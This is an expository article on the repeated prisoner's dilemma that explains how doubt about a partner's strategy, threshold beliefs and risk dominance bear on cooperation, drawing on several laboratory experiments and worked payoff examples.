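# Uncertainty about a partner's next move and trust as causes of defection in repeated social dilemmas

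## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the place of uncertainty in it

In a social dilemma, each person gains by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but all of them would be better off if nobody did. A firm setting prices against a single competitor faces this choice, as do rival states deciding how much to spend on arms. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest model of it, with two players who have two moves each. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Albert Tucker came up with the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor each offers freedom in return for testimony against the other.

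A player may defect, or make the selfish move, to gain by exploiting a cooperator. A player who is willing to cooperate may also defect because they expect their partner to. An observer who sees only the moves cannot tell these two motives apart. The second explanation, doubt about the partner, suggests that people would cooperate more if they could reassure one another. Whether it can be right depends first on the game, because in some games doubt about the partner gives a self-interested player no reason to change their move.

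### The payoffs and the single round

Four payoffs define the game. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects on a cooperator; R is the reward for mutual cooperation; P is the punishment for mutual defection; and S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. Many authors also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns at exploiting each other. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had students at New York University play several versions for money, one of them with these payoffs in points:

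| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 40 | S = 12 |
| **Defect** | T = 50 | P = 25 |

Subtracting P from each payoff and dividing by R − P makes mutual cooperation worth 1 and mutual defection worth 0. Exploiting a cooperator then yields 1 + g, where g = (T − R)/(R − P), and cooperating with a defector yields −l, where l = (P − S)/(R − P). In the example, g = 10/15, or 0.67, and l = 13/15, or 0.87, so the temptation to defect is two thirds of the gain from mutual cooperation, and the loss from being exploited is somewhat larger. The rescaling is harmless only if people's choices do not depend on the constants it removes. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey that pools data from 15 papers, found no significant effect of these constants.

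Suppose the players meet only once, and one of them thinks the partner will cooperate with probability q. She expects 40q + 12(1 − q) points from cooperating and 50q + 25(1 − q) from defecting. Defecting gives her 13 − 3q more points, which is 13 if the partner is sure to defect and 10 if the partner is sure to cooperate. If she cares only about her own points, she will defect even when she has no doubt about the partner's move, so doubt cannot be the cause of her defection.

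That holds for players who maximise their own payoffs. Someone who would rather match a cooperator than exploit one values R above T, and for that person the game is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. If both players have this preference, the game has two Nash equilibria (pairs of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone), mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Each player's better move then depends on what the partner does, even in a single round.

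The argument also assumes that the partner cannot respond to one's move. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The one whose corn ripens later could help first, but he expects no help in return, so he does not, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security". Expectations matter here, because helping first would be worthwhile if it brought help in return. But Hume's farmer is certain that his neighbour, who has no kindness for him, will not help once her own corn is in.

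The same structure appears in larger groups. In a public-goods game, each player decides how much of an endowment to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all players. With four players and a multiplier of two, a contributor gets back half of each unit she puts in, but all four double their money if they contribute everything.

### How repetition makes expectations matter

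When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can respond to the other's earlier moves. In theory and in most recent experiments, the number of rounds is random. After each round, the pair plays another with a fixed probability δ, called the continuation probability. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), or two at δ = 1/2 and four at δ = 3/4. In Dal Bó's 2005 experiment, *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, a participant rolled a four-sided die in front of the others after every round to determine whether play continued.

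A strategy for such a game specifies what a player does after every possible history of play. Under always defect, a player defects in every round. Under grim trigger, a player cooperates until either player defects, then defects in every later round. Under tit-for-tat, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move, so the player cooperates again if the partner returns to cooperation, which never happens under grim trigger. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat are both forms of conditional cooperation.

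Consider a player who knows that her partner follows grim trigger. If she cooperates throughout, she earns 1 per round in rescaled payoffs, or 1/(1 − δ) in expectation over the whole game. If she defects at once she earns 1 + g in the first round, and from then on the partner defects, so the best she can do is defect as well and earn 0. Waiting does not help her, since as long as both have cooperated every new round looks just like the first. Cooperation is therefore at least as good as defection if

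1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, which rearranges to δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

In the example this gives 0.67/1.67, or 0.4. Ghidoni and Suetens, in *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games*, write the same condition in the original payoffs as δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which gives 10/25, again 0.4. At δ = 3/4, steady cooperation with a grim-trigger partner brings an expected 160 points, while defecting brings 125, made up of 50 in the first round and an expected 75 after it. At δ = 1/4, cooperating brings about 53 points and defecting about 58. No strategy punishes a defection more severely than grim trigger does, so below the critical level mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium under any other strategy either. A payoff maximiser then defects, as she would in a single round, even if she is certain that her partner would have cooperated as long as she did.

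The condition predicts real behaviour to some extent. Dal Bó used two similar payoff tables with critical levels of about 0.54 and 0.45. With δ set at one half, between the two levels, both players cooperated in 3 percent of rounds under the first table and in 19 percent under the second.

Above the critical level, cooperation does not become the only reasonable course. Against a partner who always defects, grim trigger loses 13 points in the first round and never makes them up, so the best reply to always defect is always defect, at any δ. Mutual defection, as *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of people who play the game with an AI partner, points out, is an equilibrium of every repeated prisoner's dilemma. Here are the expected totals at δ = 3/4 for a player who chooses between the two strategies at the start:

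| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 160 | 87 |
| **Always defect** | 125 | 100 |

This is now a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The players still care only about points, but each does best by doing what the other does. A selfish player who is sure of facing a conditional cooperator should cooperate, and one who is sure of facing a defector should defect. The two strategies have the same expected payoff at a threshold belief p* between these certainties. Doubt about the partner could therefore explain defection.

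Considering only two strategies is a drastic simplification. According to the folk theorem, players who are patient enough can sustain almost any division of the gains in equilibrium, including patterns in which they alternate. Andres (2023), in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, defends the simplification by noting that most laboratory subjects follow either grim trigger or always defect in games with a continuation probability of 0.75 or less. Andres also points out that the equilibrium condition contains g but not l. The sucker's payoff, S, drops out because the derivation assumes that the partner will cooperate, and a player who is sure of that need not consider the loss from being exploited. If S influences what people do, they are probably not so sure that their partner will cooperate.

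### When the last round is known

Everything above assumes that the players never know a round to be the last. Suppose instead that they know they will play exactly four. In the fourth round, they have no future cooperation to protect, so each faces the single-round game and defects. In the third, both know that the fourth will bring defection whatever they do now, so they gain nothing by cooperating and defect there too. The same reasoning applies to the second round and then to the first. This is backward induction, and for payoff maximisers who are certain of each other's rationality, it makes mutual defection in every round the only outcome. Swistak (2025), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, likewise finds a single, inefficient equilibrium when the length is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

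A random ending is an unusual kind of uncertainty because the players know the exact odds that the game will stop, but not when it will. Selfish players can cooperate only because the game has no definite end.

Dal Bó compared games of random length with games fixed at two or four rounds, matched so that the expected number of rounds was the same. In the first round of the longer games, 46 percent of players cooperated when the length was random and 35 percent when it was fixed. In the fourth round, which was the last of the fixed games, the figures were 35 and 11 percent, and the lower figure was about the same as in single-round games. When Dal Bó asked people in a separate experiment to estimate the length of a random game, 93 percent gave the correct number or a lower one, so the extra cooperation did not come from players expecting more rounds than there would be.

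Still, 35 percent is a long way from the zero that backward induction predicts. In long games of fixed length, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, people behave much as they do in games of indefinite length until the last few rounds. One explanation, which David Kreps and colleagues worked out in 1982, is that the chain of certainties is too demanding. If a player gives some probability to the partner's being a tit-for-tat player, there are equilibria in which both cooperate until close to the end, because even a selfish player gains by keeping the partner's cooperation alive. Doubt about the partner here works in favour of cooperation, since what destroyed it was the certainty of facing a payoff maximiser. (There are also plenty of equilibria in the same game with very little cooperation, so the result shows what is possible rather than what to expect.)

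### Four kinds of uncertainty

The claim that uncertainty undermines cooperation can refer to different kinds of uncertainty. *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* (Costa, Arantes and Keating, 2022) distinguishes social uncertainty, about what others will decide, from environmental uncertainty, about the features of the dilemma itself. A finer division is useful for repeated games.

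Players may be unsure of the payoffs. In some experiments, each combination of moves leads to a lottery with known odds instead of a fixed sum. In others, players don't know how large a shared resource is or how many people draw on it. In the studies that Costa and colleagues review, uncertainty about the size of the resource reduces cooperation, while uncertainty about the size of the group tends to increase it.

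Players may be unsure what their partner has just done. Under imperfect monitoring, a player sees the partner's move only with error, so a bad signal may mean that the partner defected or that the signal was wrong. This makes conditional cooperation hard to carry out even when both players intend it. Dal Bó cites an experiment by Masaki Aoyagi and Guillaume Fréchette in which cooperation fell as the signals became noisier. Because this uncertainty is about a past move, a more accurate signal would remove it.

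A player may also be uncertain about the partner's preferences, such as whether the partner cares only about their own points or also about fairness or the other player's welfare. Ghidoni and Suetens note that when preferences differ, each player has their own critical δ. A sufficiently generous person may be willing to return cooperation when δ is below the standard level, and a spiteful one may refuse even when δ is well above it. Uncertainty about whether the partner is the tit-for-tat player that Kreps and colleagues imagined also belongs in this category, if that player is someone who likes to reciprocate.

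Strategic uncertainty can remain even when all of this is settled. Suppose two players know the payoffs and δ, see every move without error, and know that they both care only about points. At δ = 3/4 in the example, they still face two equilibria, and neither player can tell from the description of the game which one the other has in mind. In practice, strategic uncertainty is hard to separate from uncertainty about preferences, because a person who wonders what sort of partner she has will also wonder what the partner will do. But the two can require different remedies. Proof that the partner is selfish would resolve the uncertainty about his preferences but leave his choice of strategy as uncertain as before.

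The experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled in their survey come fairly close to isolating strategic uncertainty, because they all use fixed payoffs, a known continuation probability and error-free observation. By the seventh repeated game, 14 percent of players cooperated in the first round where mutual cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and 49 percent where it could. About half the players therefore still defected in the first round of games in which purely selfish players could have sustained cooperation. Strategic uncertainty is an obvious possible reason, but experimenters can't control what players want, and some of those who defected may simply have preferred to exploit whoever they met.

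## How much confidence in a partner cooperation requires

If people defect because they doubt their partners, even in games where cooperation is an equilibrium, defection should be most common in games where cooperating requires the most confidence. In those games, a player loses a lot by cooperating with a defector and gains little by cooperating with a cooperator. Theorists can calculate how much confidence a game requires, and experimenters have tested whether people cooperate less when it requires more.

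### The threshold belief

Suppose a player chooses between grim trigger and always defect at the start of a repeated game. She thinks that her partner plays grim trigger with probability p and always defects with probability 1 − p. Against a grim-trigger partner, she earns 1/(1 − δ) in rescaled payoffs with grim trigger and 1 + g with always defect. Against a defector, grim trigger costs her l in the first round and earns nothing afterwards, while always defect earns nothing at all. Her expected totals are therefore

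grim trigger: p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)l

always defect: p(1 + g)

Setting the two equal and collecting the terms in p on the left gives

p[δ/(1 − δ) − g] = (1 − p)l

because 1/(1 − δ) − 1 equals δ/(1 − δ). The expression in square brackets is her gain from choosing grim trigger if the partner turns out to be a conditional cooperator: the value of cooperation in all later rounds, less the temptation she passes up in the first. On the right is the loss l, which she suffers if the partner turns out to be a defector. Solving for p gives the threshold belief:

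p* = (1 − δ)l / (δ − (1 − δ)(g − l))

Grim trigger has the higher expected payoff if she puts the probability that her partner is a conditional cooperator above p*. Any probability below p* leads a payoff maximiser to always defect, so economists also call p* the size of that strategy's basin of attraction. When δ is below the critical level g/(1 + g), the gain in square brackets is negative, so no belief justifies cooperating and p* is defined as 1.

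The calculation is easier to follow in points. With the example payoffs (T = 50, R = 40, P = 25, S = 12), it runs as follows:

| | δ = 1/2 | δ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Gain from grim trigger if the partner plays grim trigger** | 80 − 75 = 5 | 160 − 125 = 35 |
| **Loss from grim trigger if the partner always defects** | 50 − 37 = 13 | 100 − 87 = 13 |
| **p\*** | 13/(13 + 5) = 0.72 | 13/(13 + 35) = 0.27 |

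Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in both columns because δ exceeds the critical value of 0.4. But to cooperate at δ = 1/2, a player needs to believe that nearly three in four partners are conditional cooperators, while at δ = 3/4 slightly more than one in four is enough. The loss from meeting a defector is 13 points in both cases, since a grim-trigger player is exploited only once, but the longer game increases the gain from meeting a cooperative partner.

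The threshold depends on the possible loss, l, which the equilibrium condition leaves out. If S falls from 12 to 0, the critical δ stays at 0.4, but l rises from 13 to 25 points, which raises the threshold from 0.72 to 0.83 at δ = 1/2 and from 0.27 to 0.42 at δ = 3/4. Spagnolo and Blonski started from this omission in an early version of *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*. Economists commonly model price-fixing agreements and informal contracts as equilibria of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but many of these cooperative equilibria looked implausible once Spagnolo and Blonski took the payoff from being cheated into account.

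### Risk dominance

The standard they used comes from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who proposed in 1988 a way to choose between two equilibria of the same game. A strategy is risk dominant if it is the better choice for a player who thinks the partner equally likely to play either one. In the simplified repeated game, grim trigger is risk dominant if p* is below one half, which means that the possible gain exceeds the possible loss. In terms of the continuation probability, the condition is

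δ > (g + l)/(1 + g + l)

With the example payoffs, this second critical level is 0.61. Between 0.4 and 0.61, two players can sustain cooperation if each is confident enough that the other will cooperate, but a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect does better by defecting. In the published version of the paper, Blonski and Spagnolo (2015) describe the all-defect equilibrium as uniquely safe and measure the riskiness of every cooperative equilibrium against it.

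The figure of one half is a convention, because players need not consider the two strategies equally likely. Experiments are needed to show whether behaviour really changes at that point. Blonski and Spagnolo varied the sucker's payoff in an experiment with Peter Ockenfels, and cooperation changed with it, although the equilibrium condition did not. Two of their games had δ = 3/4 and g = 1. The threshold was 0.33 in the first, where l was 1, and 0.80 in the second, where l was 8. Very few participants cooperated in the second game.

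### Evidence from games with two players

The example payoffs come from Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, in which 266 students each played between 23 and 77 repeated games, with a randomly chosen partner in each. Each student played only one of six versions of the game, which combined three values of R with two values of δ. The table ranks the versions by threshold and gives the percentage of players who cooperated in the first round.

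| R | δ | p* | First repeated game | All repeated games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 3/4 | 0.16 | 57 | 85 |
| 40 | 3/4 | 0.27 | 37 | 61 |
| 48 | 1/2 | 0.38 | 57 | 39 |
| 40 | 1/2 | 0.72 | 54 | 19 |
| 32 | 3/4 | 0.81 | 34 | 26 |
| 32 | 1/2 | 1 | 34 | 10 |

In the first repeated game, cooperation was only weakly related to the threshold. With R at 40, more players even cooperated in the shorter game than in the longer one. Over the whole session, the games ranked as expected by cooperation, except that those with thresholds of 0.72 and 0.81 were reversed.

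Experience could produce this pattern if p* is a tipping point for the group. When the share of conditional cooperators is above p*, cooperators earn more on average than defectors, so players who learn from their results should move towards cooperation. When the share is below p*, they should move towards defection. The first column of percentages can serve as a rough measure of the initial share. In five of the six versions, cooperation then moved in the predicted direction. The exception is the game with R = 48 and δ = 1/2, where 57 percent cooperated at first, well above the threshold of 0.38, but the session average was only 39 percent.

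Players were also more likely to open a game with cooperation if their partner in the previous game, usually a different person, had done so. In the running example, the difference was 34 percentage points at δ = 3/4 and 8 points at δ = 1/2. Dal Bó and Fréchette consider this consistent with players revising their estimate of how many others cooperate, but concede that other psychological processes could have the same effect.

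Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey (2018) extends the comparison to 2,415 people in 32 versions of the game. By the seventh repeated game, 56 percent of players cooperated in the first round where cooperation was risk dominant and 16 percent where it was not. By the fifteenth, the figures were 63 and 20 percent. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in single-round games. The threshold p* made little difference to experienced players when it was above one half, but below that, cooperation rose by about 11 percentage points for every 0.1 drop in p*. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) re-estimated the relationship for players who had played at least 15 repeated games. They estimated that 24 percent of these players cooperate in the first round at a threshold of 0.69, 50 percent at 0.33 and 84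 percent at 0.04.

Risk dominance does not guarantee cooperation. Three of the games in the survey had a continuation probability of 7/8, and cooperation was risk dominant in all of them. In the game with a threshold of about 0.05, 86 percent of players opened with cooperation. Only about a third did in the other two, which had thresholds of 0.29 and 0.35. This surprised Dal Bó and Fréchette because players in single-round coordination games usually settle on an equilibrium that is both risk dominant and better for everyone.

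The threshold helps explain cooperation even in games with a known last round, where grim trigger is not an equilibrium strategy. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) found that the payoffs and length of such games strongly affect how many people cooperate at the start, contrary to what backward induction predicts. The size of the basin of attraction accounts for an important part of this effect.

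These correlations fit the idea that people defect because they doubt their partner will cooperate, but they do not establish it. Raising R or δ lowers p* but also makes mutual cooperation more valuable, and players might respond to that value itself. The data also do not show that p* is the right summary of the payoffs. The distance between δ and the critical level for risk dominance predicts cooperation about as well, and the two measures were so closely correlated in past experiments (−0.92) that Dal Bó and Fréchette could not separate them. In one of their regressions, a larger exploitation loss l is associated with less cooperation even with p* included, while a larger g is not, so people may give more weight to being exploited than the formula for p* does. However, that regression includes an effect of p* only for games where cooperation is risk dominant, so l may just reflect differences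 among the other games.

### More partners, same payoffs

Adding players can avoid the first of these problems, because cooperation requires more confidence in a larger group even if the payoffs stay the same. In the experiment by Boczoń and colleagues, a player's payoff depended on her own move and on whether all the other members of her group had cooperated. Each player earned $20 if everyone cooperated and $11 if everyone defected. A player who defected while all the others cooperated earned $29, and a cooperator earned $2 if at least one of the others defected. After rescaling, g and l are both 1, so with δ at 3/4 the two-player threshold is one third.

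In a group of N, a player gains from cooperating only if all N − 1 others are conditional cooperators, so the probability that they all are must exceed the two-player threshold of one third. If she judges each of them separately and gives each a probability p of being a conditional cooperator, the probability that they all are is p^(N − 1). She therefore needs p to exceed (1/3)^(1/(N − 1)), which is about 0.69 for four players. Cooperation is then no longer risk dominant, even though the payoffs have not changed.

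She might instead think that the people in the room are all of one kind, so that either all of them cooperate or none do. Three partners are then no riskier than one, and the threshold stays at 0.33. To find out which rule describes behaviour better, the experimenters added games in which cooperating cost $1 instead of $9, so a lone defector earned $21 and a disappointed cooperator $10. This lowers the two-player threshold to 1/27, or about 0.04. With independent judgements, the threshold rises to 0.33 in a group of four and 0.69 in a group of ten. If people do judge each partner independently, a $1 game with four players should produce as much cooperation as a $9 game with two.

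Each of 252 students at the University of Pittsburgh played 20 repeated games in one of the four versions. The last two columns show the percentage of players who cooperated in the final five games.

| Players | Cost of cooperating | p*, others judged independently | p*, others all alike | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50.3 | 45.0 |
| 4 | $9 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
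| 4 | $1 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 79.2 | 40.9 |
| 10 | $1 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 35.7 | 18.5 |

When failed cooperation cost $9, going from two players to four nearly eliminated cooperation, so it is very hard to argue that people treat their partners as a single block. Cooperation in the same four-player game became almost universal once the players could chat beforehand. The two games with an independent threshold of 0.33 had similar cooperation rates in later rounds, at 45 and 41 percent, but in the first round the rate was much higher in the $1 game. Boczoń and colleagues conclude that the threshold is a better predictor of whether groups sustain cooperation than of whether individuals attempt it. A failed attempt costs little in the $1 games, and more people in them cooperated regardless of what the others did, which may reflect concern for the others' earnings as well as expectations.

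The games with a threshold of 0.69 have different cooperation rates even in later rounds. In an earlier version of the study, Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021) described changes in payoffs and in group size as direct substitutes in their effect on successful coordination. The 2024 version reports a gap of 18 percentage points in later rounds between the expensive four-player game and the cheap ten-player game. Based on the two-player data, both rates should have been about 16 percent. Repeated failure probably explains the near-zero rate in the expensive game, where all four players cooperated only once in 1,145 rounds of group play.

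Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, reached a similar result by a different method. They had groups of two, three, four, six and nine play a game in which players could change their move at any moment. A player's payoff rose with the share of others who cooperated, so one defector did not wipe out all the gains from cooperation. The payoffs for universal cooperation, universal defection, a lone defector and a lone cooperator were the same in every group size, and so was the lowest continuation probability at which cooperation is an equilibrium. Cooperation still declined as groups grew. They attribute the decline to strategic uncertainty, partly because their design rules out the explanation that cooperation is harder to sustain in equilibrium in larger groups.

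They also found that cooperation fell sharply in sessions where players could choose any level between none and full. This fits the theory less well, because being able to risk a little at first and more later ought to lower the confidence a cautious player needs to begin.

Beliefs formed in one game also seem to carry over into the next. Boczoń and colleagues changed the group size halfway through some sessions, keeping the cost at $9. When groups shrank from four to two, first-round cooperation rose immediately from 18 to 60 percent. When groups grew from two to four, cooperation did not change at first, but then declined game by game to 17 percent by the end. People who had been cooperating with one partner apparently expected the same of three, and lowered that expectation only after several disappointments.

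Confidence in the other players does not always make cooperation worthwhile. In a further version with four players and a cost of $9, the group succeeded if any two members cooperated, rather than two out of two. A player's cooperation makes a difference in this game only if exactly one of the other three cooperates. If none does, her effort is wasted, and if two or more do, the group succeeds without her and she would rather free-ride. At these payoffs, no belief about the others is favourable enough to justify conditional cooperation, so the threshold is 1. Players cooperated in 23 percent of rounds, compared with 47 percent in the ordinary two-player game, and groups succeeded in 26 percent of rounds, compared with 36 percent. The results still contradict the theory in one comparison, because the threshold is lower in the game that requires all four players to cooperate, yet groups in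 that game almost never succeeded.

### Low expectations and real uncertainty

"Strategic uncertainty" is a slightly misleading name for what the threshold measures, because reducing uncertainty can also reduce cooperation. A player who gives even odds to the two possibilities is as uncertain as she can be, yet at δ = 3/4 in the example she should cooperate, because 0.5 is well above 0.27. If she then learned that her partner always defects, she would have no uncertainty about him and would defect. For someone who maximises expected payoff, information or reassurance leads to cooperation only if it raises p above the threshold.

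Players can also differ in how certain they are of the same estimate. For example, two players at δ = 3/4 might both put the chance p of meeting a conditional cooperator at 0.4. One has seen hundreds of games and knows that 40 percent of people cooperate. The other has no experience and thinks the share is equally likely to be 10 or 70 percent. The expected advantage of grim trigger over always defect is 48p − 13 points, or 6.2 points for the first player. For the second, it is the average of −8.2 and 20.6, which is also 6.2. Because the advantage is linear in p, only the average estimate matters, and both players should cooperate. If anything, the inexperienced player has an additional reason to try cooperation early in a session with many partners, since she has more to learn from the result.

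Her lack of experience could keep her from cooperating if she is averse to ambiguity, meaning that she dislikes not knowing the odds. In an extreme form of this attitude, a player judges each option by the worst odds she considers possible. If the worst case she considers is a 10 percent share of cooperators, she expects 94 points from grim trigger and 102.5 from always defect, so she defects. The experienced player, who knows that the share is 40 percent, expects 116 points from grim trigger and 110 from always defect, and cooperates. The uncertainty itself causes the inexperienced player's defection, because she would cooperate if she were sure that the share was 40 percent.

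Risk aversion is a dislike of variable payoffs even when the odds are known. Grim trigger is riskier than always defect because its expected total is either 160 or 87 points, compared with 125 or 100. A risk-averse player therefore requires a higher p, whether or not she is sure of her estimate. The increase is fairly small at ordinary levels of risk aversion. If a player values each total by its square root, the threshold rises from 0.27 to 0.31 at δ = 3/4 and from 0.72 to 0.78 at δ = 1/2. Dal Bó and Fréchette likewise report that typical levels of risk aversion would not alter the results of their 2011 experiment.

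Most studies have found no link between risk attitudes and cooperation in repeated games. Of the four that Dal Bó and Fréchette review, only the earliest, by Gerardo Sabater-Grande and Nikolaos Georgantzis, found that risk-averse people cooperated less. It was also the only one in which participants played a single repeated game rather than several, and the only one that matched them with partners of similar risk aversion. In a further test, Katerina Sherstyuk and colleagues paid some participants for all rounds and others for the last round only. The two methods create the same incentives only for people who are neutral towards risk, yet behaviour was much the same under both. Dal Bó and Fréchette do not cover ambiguity aversion, which is closer to what most people mean by being put off by uncertainty. The evidence for the threshold therefore concerns low expectations, and does not show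 whether people would cooperate more if they held the same expectations with greater certainty.

### Where the two-strategy model is too simple

The derivation of p* allows for only two strategies, always defect and grim trigger. In 15 of the 17 games for which Dal Bó and Fréchette collected estimates of people's strategies, most players followed one of these or tit-for-tat. Replacing grim trigger with tit-for-tat leaves the threshold unchanged, because a tit-for-tat player also cooperates throughout with a cooperator and loses only once to a defector. Limiting the strategies to two works less well in the running example. At δ = 1/2, 90 percent of players followed one of five simple strategies (these three, always cooperate, and a version of tit-for-tat that opens with defection). At δ = 3/4, where far more people cooperated, only 44 percent did.

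Suspicious tit-for-tat is a version of tit-for-tat that opens with defection. Someone who plays it is ready to cooperate but wants to see the partner do so first. A grim-trigger partner responds to the opening defection by defecting in every later round, so two people who were both willing to cooperate end up defecting. In another experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette asked players to write down their strategy in advance. The share who chose suspicious tit-for-tat was 12 and 14 percent in the two games with thresholds of 0.81 and 1, and between 0 and 7 percent in the four games with thresholds below one half.

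Grim trigger also keeps the threshold low because it never forgives a defection. Blonski and Spagnolo showed that no cooperative strategy is less risky than grim trigger against a partner who always defects. Suppose conditional cooperators instead stopped cooperating only after two defections. In the example with δ = 3/4, a cooperator who met a defector would lose 13 points in the first round and in any second round, while a defector could exploit a cooperator for up to two rounds. The threshold would rise from 0.27 to 0.58, and cooperation would no longer be risk dominant. Even 0.58 is too low, because a player who expected a second chance could do better still by defecting once and cooperating from then on.

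People do seem to forgive in the two-player game in the experiment by Boczoń and colleagues. If everyone followed either grim trigger or always defect, cooperation could continue after the first round only in pairs where both players had started by cooperating. About half the players cooperated in the first round, so by chance about a quarter of pairs would have started that way. Yet the rate of cooperation in later rounds was 45 percent, so many pairs must have recovered from a bad start. Players were also much more forgiving when cooperation cost $1 than when it cost $9, which suggests that they keep trying for longer when a failed attempt costs less.

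Finally, the model gives every player the same threshold, as if everyone cared only about points. This assumption is more realistic than it may sound. In a study by Anna Dreber and colleagues that the survey describes, people who gave more in a dictator game, where one player decides how much money to share with another, cooperated more in repeated games where cooperation was not an equilibrium. Where it was, generosity made no difference, and most participants said their main aim was to earn the most points in the long run.

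Players still differ in lasting ways. Those who cooperated in the first round of their first game remained 29 percentage points more likely to cooperate later. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust link with gender, intelligence, patience or training in economics that would explain this. In a 2013 experiment by Matthew Embrey and co-authors, players could propose a joint plan. Once the analysis accounted for whether a pair had agreed to cooperate, a player's first choice no longer predicted later ones. The lasting difference may therefore lie in how people respond to doubt about a partner.

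Such differences would explain why cooperation declines gradually as p* rises. If everyone had the same threshold and the same belief, either all players would cooperate or none would. If beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of players above the threshold would be 1 − p*, or 73 percent in the example at δ = 3/4 and 28 percent at δ = 1/2. The actual cooperation rates were 61 and 19 percent. Either players were less confident in one another than an even spread implies, or they wanted more confidence than p* before cooperating.

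## Fear of exploitation and temptation as separate causes of defection

Social psychologists distinguish two reasons to defect. Fear is the wish to avoid S, the payoff for cooperating when the partner defects, and greed is the wish to gain T, the payoff for defecting when the partner cooperates. The difference matters for any claim that doubt causes defection, because proof that the partner will cooperate would remove a fearful player's reason to defect but strengthen a greedy player's.

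Fearful and greedy players both defect, so experimenters change the payoffs and see whether cooperation changes. Lowering S should reduce cooperation more than raising T by the same amount if most defectors are afraid, and less if most are tempted.

### Three gaps between four payoffs

The four payoffs have three gaps between them: the temptation T − R, the gain from mutual cooperation R − P, and the exploitation loss P − S. Raising T widens only the temptation, and lowering S widens only the loss. But changing R or P changes two gaps at once. Raising R increases the gain from cooperation and shrinks the temptation, while raising P shrinks the gain and increases the loss. An experimenter who varies R or P alone therefore cannot tell which of the two changes people responded to.

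In 1967 Anatol Rapoport combined the payoffs into a single number, the index of cooperation or K-index:

K = (R − P)/(T − S)

K expresses the gain from mutual cooperation as a share of the distance between the best and the worst payoff, and people should cooperate more when it is higher. They do. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, found that cooperation rose by about 3 percentage points for every 0.1 increase in K. But two games can have the same K and give very different reasons to defect, as in this pair from Ng, Au and Lai (2024), in *The role of game riskiness on the expectation-cooperation link in social dilemmas*:

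| | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| **T, R, P, S** | 35, 30, 25, 5 | 35, 15, 10, 5 |
| **Temptation, T − R** | 5 | 20 |
| **Gain from mutual cooperation, R − P** | 5 | 5 |
| **Exploitation loss, P − S** | 20 | 5 |
| **K** | 5/30 = 0.17 | 5/30 = 0.17 |

The three gaps always add up to T − S, so K equals 1 minus the combined share of temptation and loss, regardless of how that share divides between them. Researchers who want to separate the two motives use an index for each. The fear index, (P − S)/(T − S), is 0.67 in Game A and 0.17 in Game B. The greed index, (T − R)/(T − S), is 0.17 in Game A and 0.67 in Game B. The critical continuation probability for risk dominance, (g + l)/(1 + g + l), equals 1 − K, so it does not separate the motives either. It is 0.83 in both games, although cooperation becomes an equilibrium at a continuation probability of 0.5 in Game A and only at 0.8 in Game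 B.

Game B also breaks the usual condition 2R > T + S, because the pair earns 40 points in total when one player exploits the other and 30 when both cooperate. So does any game with a greed index above one half, which complicates some of the evidence below.

### Evidence from single rounds

In a single round, a payoff maximiser defects whatever T and S are. Single-round experiments therefore show how the payoffs affect people who have some other reason to cooperate, such as concern for the partner or a wish to return cooperation.

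In *Cooperation in PD Games*, Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues (2001) varied the two payoffs that each affect only one gap. They held R and P constant and combined a high or low T with a high or low S, which gave four games. Fear and greed both predicted what people did, and greed had the greater effect. But participants learned the result of each game before playing the next, and this history also mattered. People who had already coordinated successfully with others in a different game were more likely to cooperate, especially if they had played it with the same person each time.

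Other experiments varied R or P, which makes the motives hard to separate because each of these payoffs enters two gaps. Of those that Gächter and colleagues review, one by Schmidt and co-authors changed both R and P and found effects of similar size for fear and greed. Charness and co-authors raised R and found more cooperation, which could reflect a larger gain or a smaller temptation. Another experiment raised P in steps across 11 games, with T, R and S fixed, and cooperation fell. The 96 participants, students in Bonn, also took separate tests meant to measure four motives: concern for the gains from cooperation, willingness to cooperate if others do, fear and greed. The gains from cooperation and optimism about other people each predicted cooperation. The measures of fear, aversion to losses and aversion to risk, predicted it only in an analysis that included all the motives and let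 the two aversions interact. This is weak support for fear because the experimenters ran many analyses on few people. Greed was tested with a separate money-sharing task, and participants who were more generous in it oddly cooperated less once the analysis allowed for the other motives. The experimenters' explanation is that people who dislike exploiting others usually dislike being exploited as well.

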